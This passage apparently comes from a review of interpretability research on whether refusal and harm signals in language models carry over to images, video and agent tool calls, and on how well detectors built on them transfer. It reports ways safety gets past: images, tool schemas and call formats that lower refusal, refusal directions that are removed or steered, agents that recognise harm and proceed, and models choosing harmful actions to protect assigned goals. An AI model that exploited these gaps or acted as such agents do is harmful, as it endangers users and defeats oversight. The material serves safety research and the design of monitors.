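A model might help with something harmful in a picture because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't connect it to refusal, as text models sometimes do. The model may also have no single direction for harm that exists only in the combination of a harmless picture and a harmless question. We can't tell which of these has happened from refusal rates alone.

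### What a blank image does

Refusal rates also change when the image is blank. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same harmless prompts with and without a plain white image. Some prompts were neutral, and others were borderline, meaning they sounded harmful but were not. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Neutral, text only | Neutral, blank image | Borderline, text only | Borderline, blank image |
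|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 2% | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 14% | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 16% | 13% |

Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL 8B's refusal rate on the borderline prompts by about 30 percentage points, but it didn't raise the rate in three other open models, and lowered it in two. Input length can't explain Qwen's increase. The model refused 54% of one set of prompts as plain text and 73% to 86% with blank images of increasing size, but never more than 54% when the researchers padded the text to the same number of tokens.

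These are measurements of behavior, so they don't show whether a blank image strengthens the harm signal or just makes the model quicker to refuse. Either way, a researcher who compares a text prompt with an image prompt may be measuring the effect of attaching a file, so a sound comparison needs an image in both prompts.

### Harmful pictures and pictures of harmful words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included such controls in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the models refused as plain text. They tested each one under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photo, a harmful image, and the request itself written out as an image in three styles. The accompanying text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question,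 or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image.

The image made little difference in most models when the text contained the harmful request. The table shows refusal rates for the other two kinds of text in seven of the ten models.

| Model | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful image | Harmless question, harmful words as image | List the steps, harmful image | List the steps, harmful words as image |
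|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.4% | 18.6% | 32.1% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.1% | 41.6% | 59.9% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.8% | 24.8% | 54.5% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.8% | 17.5% | 10.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 7.3% | 5.5% | 19.4% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2% | 17.4% | 32.1% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.2% | 3.5% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

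When a harmful image came with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. An unrelated harmless question deserves an answer whatever the picture shows, and Li and colleagues count these refusals as mistakes, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that the models miss visual harm. The models also refused nearly as often with ordinary photos, and the two rates were within eight points of each other in nine models. Most of these refusals therefore probably have little to do with harm in the picture.

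The instruction to list the steps is a better test, because the answer is harmful only if the image is. Given that instruction, most models refused more than half the time, so they do respond to visual harm. All ten refused more often when the image contained harmful words. The researchers attribute this to the model reading the words, which triggers the safety mechanism it learned from text. But some of the gap could arise because a written request states its purpose exactly, while a picture often leaves it unclear.

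### Neurons for text and neurons for images

Li and colleagues then searched for the neurons behind these refusals, where a neuron is one number in the output of one component of a layer. They tested each candidate by holding it at its average value for safe prompts and checking whether refusal became less likely. They found 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text, but at most nine per model for harmful images, with none for images in two models.

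Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful written requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusal of harmful images paired with the instruction to list the steps by 20 points. Refusal of text and refusal of images therefore rely partly on the same neurons, though image refusal seems to depend on them less. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, silencing these neurons cut refusal of written requests from 84.8% to 12.8%, but refusal of harmful images only from 62.1% to 37.6%.

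Silencing the image neurons lowered refusal by up to 40 points on new images from the same collections, but by no more than 6.3 points on images from elsewhere. The neurons are therefore probably responding to features of those collections rather than acting as a separate harm detector. One collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful images.

The researchers also argue that safety takes up about five directions for text and at least 50 for images. They found the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, removed increasing numbers of them, and measured the change in refusal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL, in percentage points:

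| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |

This is weak support for the claim. Removing five text directions barely affected refusal, so they can't contain most of what controls it. For images in Qwen2.5-VL, removing one direction lowered refusal by 25 points more than removing a random direction did, and removing 50 lowered it by 28 points more than removing 50 random ones, so nearly all of the effect beyond chance came from the first direction. In Qwen3-VL 2B, the effect on images grew much more, from 7 points with five directions to 42 with 50, but there is no random comparison for that model.

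### Harmful video

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 5,020 videos, showing them eight frames from each. They paired the videos with either an openly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one on the same topic. Harmful answers were more common with the harmless-sounding questions, averaging 48% compared with 36%, and refusals fell from 53% to 14%.

On 300 of the videos, the models' answers at least partly identified the harmful intent 90% of the time, so failure to recognize the harm doesn't seem to be the main cause. However, a model may identify the intent when a researcher asks for it and still not detect it while answering another question.

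The researchers next computed a refusal direction for each model from text and image data and scored the activations along it. The scales differ between models, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Harmless text | Harmful video, harmless question | Harmful video, harmful question | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
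| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −8.13 | 10.79 | 49.25 | 41.97 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 4.16 | 9.72 | 16.95 | 23.94 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | −19.29 | −0.16 | 30.15 | 3.69 |
| InternVideo2.5 8B | 18.17 | 20.70 | 27.27 | 30.88 |

Harmful footage with a harmless question scored higher than harmless text in four of the six models, and lower than harmful text in all six. This fits the idea that models detect harm in a video but connect it only weakly to refusal.

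The two Qwen models may be exceptions because of the baseline. Without the video, Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the harmless questions and Qwen2.5-VL refused 57%, the two highest rates of the six. Some of those questions may have asked about a video the model could not see, and refusals for that reason could have raised the score for harmless text. The comparison also lacks harmless videos, so the increase in the other four models could come from attaching any video, harmful or not.

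The refusal direction carries over to video. It separated refusals from other responses to videos with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96, although the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model.

The researchers then instructed the models to summarize the visual evidence and consider it before answering. Harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 0.8%, so the models could use that evidence once the instruction linked it to the decision. But this test used only harmful videos, and four of the models refused more than 90% of the time, so the same instruction might make them refuse harmless videos too.

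### Harm that exists only in the combination

A person who feels very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the attached photo shows an open fire. The question and the photo are harmless on their own, but a direct answer would be dangerous. On a benchmark of 167 such pairs, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered safely 26% of the time and LLaVA 1.5 7B 13%. They then trained both models on 1,400 examples, which paired each of 700 photos with two questions, one harmless and one dangerous only with that photo. After training, Qwen answered safely 70% of the time and LLaVA 74%.

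They then used nine standard methods to extract directions from the trained Qwen model. The table shows how well some of these directions detected dangerous combinations, and what happened to the model's answers when the researchers removed them.

| Direction or set of directions | AUROC | Change in safe answers, points | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 | −10.5 | 95% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.00 | −6.2 | 99% |
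| Logistic probe | 1.00 | −7.5 | 99% |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | −11.7 | 99% |
| Four main directions of variation | 0.80 | −24.1 | 90% |
| RePE | 0.81 | −45.0 | 40% |
| LEACE | 0.87 | −26.3 | 6% |

Four of the nine methods detected the dangerous combinations perfectly, but removing the directions they found affected safety less than removing random directions. RePE and LEACE, which remove larger parts of the activations, lowered safety far more but left most of the output incoherent. Removing the four main directions of variation was a partial exception, but it had almost no effect in a version of Qwen with different safety training.

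Lee and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal of these combinations. They selected it for its effect on refusal instead of its ability to detect harm. Steering along it reduced safe answers to 19% in Qwen and 24% in LLaVA, compared with 68% and 64% for random directions, and nearly all the output stayed coherent. The same direction also weakened refusal of openly harmful text. Harm by combination therefore seems to share a refusal mechanism with ordinary harmful requests, even though the directions that detect it best don't control that mechanism.

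The tests of directions all used models trained against this kind of harm, so they don't show whether a model without that training fails to infer the danger or infers it and answers anyway.

### Closing the gap with training

A model can also refuse a harmful request when asked to answer in text but comply when asked to mark the answer on an image. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, adapted three existing benchmarks into 15,401 harmful questions about images, such as which object to put on a conveyor belt to injure someone nearby. They asked for answers either in text or as a point or box on the image. Across five models, average refusal rates were lower for points and boxes than for text, falling from 63% to 19% on direct harm, from 76% to 17% on social stereotypes, and from 44% to 13% on physical dangers.

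Both versions used the same image and question, so a failure to see the harm is an unlikely explanation. One model, VisionReasoner 7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On stereotypes, its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked a target in over 99% of cases. This mismatch between reasoning and answer was much weaker for the other two kinds of harm.

The researchers measured where the activations lay between harmless and harmful text prompts:

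$$p(h) = \frac{(h-\mu_{\text{harmless}})\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

A score of 0 matches the average harmless prompt, and a score of 1 matches the average harmful one. Harmful requests for a point or box averaged 0.08 in VisionReasoner and 0.23 in Qwen3-VL 8B. After fine-tuning on a mixture that included refusals of such requests, these averages rose to 0.49 and 0.56. Harmless requests rose much less, from 0.04 to 0.11 in VisionReasoner and from 0.15 to 0.25 in Qwen3-VL 8B. The vision encoder and projector stayed fixed, so the change came from how the language model processed the same visual input.

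Refusal improved too, including on physical dangers, which were absent from the training data. In that category, Qwen's refusal rate for requests to mark a target rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. This is good evidence that training can bring requests about images closer to the region that harmful text occupies. But the axis comes from comparing AdvBench with Alpaca at the last token of the prompt, where an upcoming refusal is also detectable. The models may have learned to refuse requests whose harm they already recognized, without representing that harm differently.

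The form of the training examples mattered a lot. When Shayegani and colleagues kept only the safety examples with text answers, training raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78.0% to 86.5% on direct-harm questions that asked for text, but lowered it from 9.7% to 1.8% when the same questions asked for a box.

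## Whether the signal holds for agent actions

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as functions for sending email, editing files or paying bills. The prompt lists the available tools. To use one, the model writes a structured call with the tool's name and inputs, and other software carries it out. The harm comes from what the call does. Even a payment to the right vendor for the right amount is unsafe if the user only asked the agent to review the invoice.

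The harm signals described so far should also apply when a user asks an agent to do something openly harmful, because the request reads much as it would in a chat. But if the request is harmless and only the agent's action is harmful, there may be no harmful wording to detect.

### Harmful requests with tools attached

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent tasks. They presented each request as an ordinary chat, then with tools listed in the prompt but an instruction to answer in prose, and finally with an instruction to call a tool. The table shows how often the models refused. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the harm direction from the chat prompts and the one from the prompts that required a tool call.

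| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Call required | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 0.26 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% | 0.22 |
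| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 0.71 |

Refusal fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the models had to use them. An agent-style system prompt without any tools had no consistent effect.

The size of the drops is less certain. AgentHarm's requests ask for actions, so a chat model without tools may decline because it cannot act. The researchers excluded replies that cited only inability, but they counted refusals that gave no reason, which account for 65 of Llama 3.1 8B's 94 percentage points. In chat, the models also refused 23% to 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests. When tools were visible, the researchers counted a model as complying only if it called the harmful function, so harmful help in prose would have counted as a refusal. This would understate the effect of seeing the tools and overstate the effect of having to use them.

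### The signal survives but has less effect

The chat harm direction still separated harmful from harmless requests when a tool call was required, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. In four of the eight models, it separated them better than the direction computed from the tool prompts. That would be surprising if the models used a separate harm signal for requests involving tools.

The two directions differ by more than sampling noise can explain, since directions computed from separate halves of the same kind of prompt had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that partly different neurons support the harm signal in the two settings. In all seven models they could test properly, switching off the neurons most specific to one setting weakened the signal in that setting more than switching off the neurons most specific to the other. A similar test on attention heads gave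 no consistent result.

But the weaker refusal doesn't seem to come from a different direction. Gemma 4 12B has one of the lowest cosines and the smallest drop in refusal, while Qwen3 32B has one of the highest cosines and the second-largest drop. More consistently, models needed a stronger signal to refuse with tools than in chat. At the same reading along the harm direction, they refused less often with tools, and the gap was generally widest for requests that scored as less harmful.

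The researchers took these readings just before the reply begins, where their harm and refusal directions are closely aligned, so the surviving signal may be partly a remaining tendency to refuse.

If tools weaken the signal, restoring it should make the model safer. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as a trade without an approval ticket. Of the harmful requests each model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available.

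The researchers then computed a direction by comparing harmful and harmless chat requests. They call it a refusal direction, although others derive harm directions the same way. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more, so the name may not suit every model. In four of the five models, readings along the direction were lower with tools than without.

A lower reading also predicted an unsafe call in all five. The researchers measured this with AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower reading than a randomly chosen run without one. Finally, they reset the reading on each tool prompt to its value on the matching chat prompt and counted how many unsafe calls went away.

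| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls reversed | Reversed by a safer call | Cosine, chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.81 | 24% | 9% | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 20% | 6% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 13% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34% | 6% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90% | 3% | 0.80 |

In four of the models, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls, and most of those reversals happened because the model stopped calling a tool. In Gemma, it reversed 90%, but that figure comes from only about 39 unsafe runs, and in nearly all of those reversals the model also made no call. When the models still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the calls were unsafe.

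The AUC may also reflect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. A run with no tool call counts as safe, and 73% to 100% of the models' calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so predicting a call is nearly the same as predicting an unsafe call.

The calls that remained unsafe don't show that the models have a separate concept of harmful action. Gupta and colleagues restored one number at one layer, more than 80% of the way through each network, and earlier layers may already have determined the call. Refusal may also depend on several directions, like those in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

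### The format of the tool description

Developers usually describe tools to a model in a schema, a structured format that lists each tool's name, inputs and data types using brackets and quotation marks. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that this format accounts for much of the weakening of the signal. They derived a direction from harmful and harmless chat requests, then measured how well it separated the same kinds of request as they added the parts of an agent's prompt. The table gives AUROCs.

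| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| The same, with tools in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, with a schema of made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

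Rewriting the schema as plain text recovered most of the loss, even though the model still had the tools' names and purposes. Replacing the schema's words with nonsense while keeping its structure hardly helped. The format therefore matters more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action.

Some of the drop from chat occurs because the direction changes between chat and agent prompts. When the researchers computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834, which recovers half of the drop. The other half appears to be a real loss of separation, at least along a difference-in-means direction.

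Llama's activations also shifted in a consistent way when a harmful request came with a schema instead of plain text. Subtracting this shift raised refusal from 5.0% to 47.5% and cut harmful calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the output unusable. The test didn't include a random direction for comparison, which would have made it more convincing, but general damage to the model wouldn't easily explain the many valid refusals at the lower strength.

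The format affected behavior in other models too. When the researchers had each model judge a request's safety before acting, the average refusal rate across four models was 45.0% with schemas and 70.6% with plain text. GPT-5.4 mini instead refused less often with plain text (57.4%) than with schemas (66.4%), although it also handled more requests correctly overall with plain text.

The format of the reply also affects how often models choose harmful actions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) placed models in fictional scenarios where pursuing a goal conflicted with avoiding harm. In the same scenarios, models chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when they answered in free text and 73.8% when they had to answer with a tool call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports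 that, in tool use generally, an agent's prompt pushes the model toward calling a tool by default, and the meaning of the request can suppress that push. A harm signal strong enough to stop a written answer might be too weak to stop a tool call.

### Harmful calls without harmful words

Harmless requests that lead to harmful tool calls are a better test of whether models have a separate concept of harmful action. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) used matched pairs of agent transcripts, one safe and one unsafe, to compare this harm, which they call unsafe tool use, with openly harmful content.

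The test for unsafe tool use has 180 pairs of transcripts from a benchmark called TraceSafe. The transcripts in each pair have the same messages and the same final tool call, and differ only in the description of the called tool. In one pair, the user gives the agent a Twitter login so that it can post a summary. The safe version of the login tool labels its inputs as a username and a password. The unsafe version labels them "u" and "p" with no explanation, so the description no longer shows which input is for the password.

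The 258 pairs for harmful content came from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations with agents. The two transcripts in each pair share a scenario and tools, but only one contains harmful content. For example, a user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and the agent declines in one transcript and helps in the other.

At every layer, the researchers computed a difference in means for each kind of harm at the last token. They then checked how often it scored the unsafe transcript above the safe one in held-out pairs. For unsafe tool use, this accuracy reached 98% in general-purpose models and 94% in guard models, which are trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Yet the guard models' own outputs did no better than chance on these pairs, though they ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly.

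Jiao and Anderson also checked whether the tool-use direction was just detecting a badly described tool somewhere in the prompt. They made the same edit to a tool the agent never called. In Qwen3 4B, the direction ranked the edited transcript as less safe than the original only 54% of the time, compared with 98% when the edit was to a tool the agent did call.

The tool-use and harmful-content directions had a cosine similarity near zero through most layers of both Qwen and Llama. Split-half checks on each kind of harm gave similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so correcting for noise would barely change the near-zero similarity between the two directions. In all three guard models, the directions also ranked pairs of their own kind of harm more accurately than pairs of the other kind.

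Some of the difference could come from using two benchmarks, so the researchers repeated the comparison within a third, ATBench. They first removed the direction that separates all of ATBench's unsafe transcripts from its safe ones, then trained a detector for each kind of harm. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. These low scores are weak evidence of separate signals because, as with category residuals, removing a direction pooled from only two categories pushes their remaining signals in opposite directions. Scores would probably fall below 0.5 even if the model represented the two harms quite similarly.

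### What a cosine near zero can show

A monitor that uses only the harmful-content direction will miss this kind of unsafe tool use, even if safe and unsafe cases are far apart in some other direction. The fraction of the gap between safe and unsafe cases that a monitor detects equals the cosine between its direction and that gap, which is near zero here.

This doesn't show that models have a separate concept of harmful action, because the tool-use pairs differ only in how well the prompt describes the called tool. Their direction may therefore represent poor documentation of a tool in use. The subtraction cancels any danger signal that both transcripts share, such as a response to the user handing over a password. TraceSafe's labels also mark a hazard in the description, and the researchers didn't rerun the agents to see whether the password went to the wrong place.

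The harmful-content direction is ambiguous too. In the drone example, the safe agent refuses and the unsafe one answers. If many pairs follow this pattern, the direction partly separates answering from refusing.

Perpendicular directions can also contribute to the same judgment, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses when the sum of two numbers is high enough. Harmful content and unsafe tool use could likewise be two inputs to one concept of danger. Jiao and Anderson did not steer or remove either direction, so their results can't rule this out.

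A better test would change only the user's permission. In one transcript the user would ask the agent to pay an invoice, and in the other only to review it. In both, the agent would make the same payment with the same well-described tool. Researchers could find the direction that separates the two transcripts in the model's activations, add it while the model processes other harmless calls, and ask the model whether the action would cause harm. If the model answered yes, and adding the harmful-content direction had no such effect on calls, the case for a separate concept would be much stronger.

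The researchers used their findings to build a detector, TACIT, which reads a model's activations after a complete transcript. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts. When trained and tested on the same six benchmarks, a simple linear probe on Qwen3 4B scored 80.7 and a version that combined several layers scored 86.2. The best guard model scored 62.3. When the researchers left each test benchmark out of training, the two versions scored 62.6 and 65.7, and the guard model scored 61.1. Much of TACIT's advantage therefore depends on having seen transcripts from the same source, a problem that also affected Fomin's probes.

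### Agents that recognize a harm and proceed

A harmful action can also follow from facts that are each harmless on their own. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, tested this with computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen and clicking. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The session uses a 40 °C hot tub, according to another page, but no page contains a warning.

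The open-weight and other general-purpose models in the main comparison carried out such harms in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 never confirmed a harmful booking, but it did not complete 22% of the harmless versions.

Agents reached the page with the crucial fact in at least 99.3% of runs, so failure to open it doesn't explain the harms. The researchers showed some of the models all the relevant pages and asked whether to go ahead. With reasoning turned on, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. Yet when acting as agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had said to stop in more than 80% of those cases. The conflict appeared in one DeepSeek model's written reasoning in at least 81% of the runs that ended in harm. Without reasoning,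 the models often misjudged the danger in the first place.

This suggests that agents often recognize harm without acting on it, but they may also have lost the evidence. At each step, an agent had the current screenshot, the two before it and its own earlier replies, but not its earlier reasoning. It could read about the pregnancy in an email and note the danger in its reasoning, then have neither in its input when it reached the confirmation page. When the researchers paused DeepSeek agents at that page and asked whether to proceed, the agents said to stop in 2% to 14% of harmful tasks if the relevant fact had come from an email, and in 29% to 45% if it was on the client record in front of them.

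Memory may also help explain why a warning's location matters so much. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out the harmful action when the same sentence appeared in different places.

| Location of the warning | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| Colleague's email, on screen | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| User's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
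| User's instruction | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The user's instruction presumably stays in the agent's input throughout, while the email disappears after a few steps. A user who repeats a colleague's warning may also seem to care about it more.

The weak connection also appears with limits unrelated to harm. Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety limits in some tasks with limits on spending or entitlement, such as a cap on the price of a tour. With reasoning, the agents broke 93% of these limits when the limits appeared only on screen, compared with 53% of the safety limits. The danger made some difference, but the agents were poor at applying any fact from an earlier page. The study measured only behavior, so it can't show what happened to a harm signal inside the models.

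### A separate concept or a weak connection

These results could mean that models have a separate concept of harmful action, which safety training on text has largely missed. They could also mean that models have one concept of harm that influences tool calls less than written answers.

For openly harmful requests, the evidence favors a weak connection between the harm signal and refusal. Directions derived from chat prompts detect harm in tool prompts about as well as directions derived from the tool prompts themselves, yet the models refuse tool prompts less. Rewriting a schema as plain text also strengthens the signal and usually restores some refusal, which would be odd if the models lacked the concept of harm. The low cosines between chat and tool directions in models such as Llama 3.1 8B show that the signal changes, but a rotated direction can still represent the same concept. For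 example, chat training rotated Gemma 3's harm direction by 73 degrees, and harm remained readable.

For harmful calls that follow harmless requests, neither explanation has much support yet. Jiao and Anderson's measurements are the most relevant, but they cover a narrow set of cases. Unsafe tool use also includes paying without permission, obeying an instruction hidden in a web page and sending private data to the wrong person. These actions may have no more in common than malware and hate do. When the researchers trained their simple probe on the other five benchmarks, which contain many such cases, it scored 41.7 on TraceSafe, below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. A badly placed threshold could explain the low score, but the result gives little reason to expect one direction to cover every kind of harmful action.

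## What this means for defenses trained on one kind of harm

Developers have many examples of some harms and few of others. A company with thousands of malware requests and hardly any requests about a newer danger might hope that a defense trained on the malware requests will also stop the newer ones. Whether it does depends on the angle between the two harm directions, and on whether the defense detects harm or changes how the model answers.

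### A malware detector meets another harm

Suppose a developer builds a detector from malware requests alone, and harmful malware requests score on average 4 standard deviations above harmless ones along the malware direction. The developer sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average.

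If another harm has a direction with cosine $\rho$ to the malware direction, its gap on this detector is $4\rho$, and the detector catches a share of

$$\Phi(4\rho - 2.33)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $x$ standard deviations from its mean. The detector catches about 95% of malware requests, 89% of a harm at a cosine of 0.89, 53% at 0.6, and 1% at 0, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. The two middle cosines are the averages that Zhao and colleagues found for hate in Qwen2, 0.89 between refusal directions and 0.6 between harmfulness directions.

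The calculation assumes that every harm is equally far from its harmless counterparts, that harmless requests on every subject have the same average score, and that scores scatter equally in all directions. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. At cosine 0.6, the detector would catch 90% of the harm if the gap were 6 instead of 4, but only 30% if it were 3.

At a cosine of 0.6, the AUROC would still be about 0.96, even though the detector would miss nearly half of the harmful requests. A researcher who reported only the AUROC could reasonably call the transfer excellent.

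### One detector or eleven

The developer could instead build a detector for each of CatQA's 11 categories and raise an alarm whenever any of them fires. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and they err independently, they flag

$$1 - 0.99^{11} \approx 10.5\%$$

of harmless requests. Detectors with overlapping directions tend to fire on the same harmless requests, so at a pairwise cosine of 0.6 the figure is about 6%. The developer can bring it back to 1% by raising every threshold, but each detector then catches less. The table shows the share of harmful requests caught under the same assumptions, with total false alarms always at 1%.

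| Detector | Cosine 0.89 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the same category | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Built for one other category | 89% | 53% | 1% |
| One detector, average of all 11 directions | 93% | 81% | 13% |
| Eleven detectors, one per category | 93% | 87% | 81% |

When the directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, replacing a single-category detector with the average of all 11 directions raises the catch rate from 53% to 81%. Using 11 separate detectors instead adds only six percentage points. Covering every category in the training data therefore matters much more than the number of directions, unless the directions are close to perpendicular.

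A developer can also combine several harm directions in one classifier. Aziz and colleagues did this for languages. They computed a harm direction for each high-resource language, kept the ten main axes of those directions, and trained a classifier on activations' coordinates along those axes. The same method would work with categories of harm in place of languages. The classifier needs only one threshold, so false alarms don't accumulate as they would with a separate detector for each direction.

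Real detectors also exceed their false-alarm targets. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set thresholds for four kinds of probe on Qwen2.5 32B, aiming for 1% false alarms. The probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8% of new safe answers. Only 51 safe answers were available for setting the thresholds, so each one changed the measured false-alarm rate by about two percentage points. If 11 independent detectors each flagged 4% of harmless inputs, together they would flag 36%.

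### What fifty more examples can do

Zhao and colleagues built the detector Latent Guard from their harmfulness score, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts it flagged in four of the eight categories in the OpenAI moderation dataset. Llama Guard 3 is a separate language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

| Detector | Sexual content | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
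|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.4 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 50.0 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 20.8 |
| The same, with added examples | 94.1 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 83.3 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 83.3 |
| The same, with added examples | 94.9 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 91.7 |

The added examples, about 50 texts of the kind being tested, make up a third of the enlarged harmful set, so they move its average a long way toward the new material. A developer who finds a gap in coverage can apparently close much of it in an afternoon, provided the false alarm rate stays acceptable.

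Llama 2's higher starting rates could reflect its closer harm categories or just a detector that flags too much. The ToxicChat results help to choose between these explanations, because they include safe prompts. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the two flagging rates imply a distance between the groups:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{unsafe flagged}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{safe flagged})$$

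| Detector | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Implied distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% | 1.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 31.7% | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% | 0.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 0.2 |

On ToxicChat, the Llama 2 version is the worst at separating the two groups, and it catches more only because it flags more texts from both. Closer categories could still have helped on the moderation texts, which are a different dataset, but a low threshold seems the more likely reason.

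Larger guard models have coverage gaps too. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, reports that most agent-specific guards did worse than ordinary ones on openly harmful requests. It suggests that the training data contained too few such requests. After 1,000 examples of harmful intent were added, the guard's F1 score rose by 7.8 points on those requests and fell by only 0.2 on another part of the benchmark.

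### Probes for chemical and biological misuse

For the most dangerous subjects, some researchers don't rely on transfer. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for biological and chemical misuse in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families. Kramár and colleagues similarly built probes only for cyberattacks.

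The difficulty here is that scientists use the same words as people with bad intentions. A probe that reacts to its highest-scoring words will flag harmless work in a laboratory. He and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over every 16-token window, then average the eight highest windows:

$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar{z}_t$$

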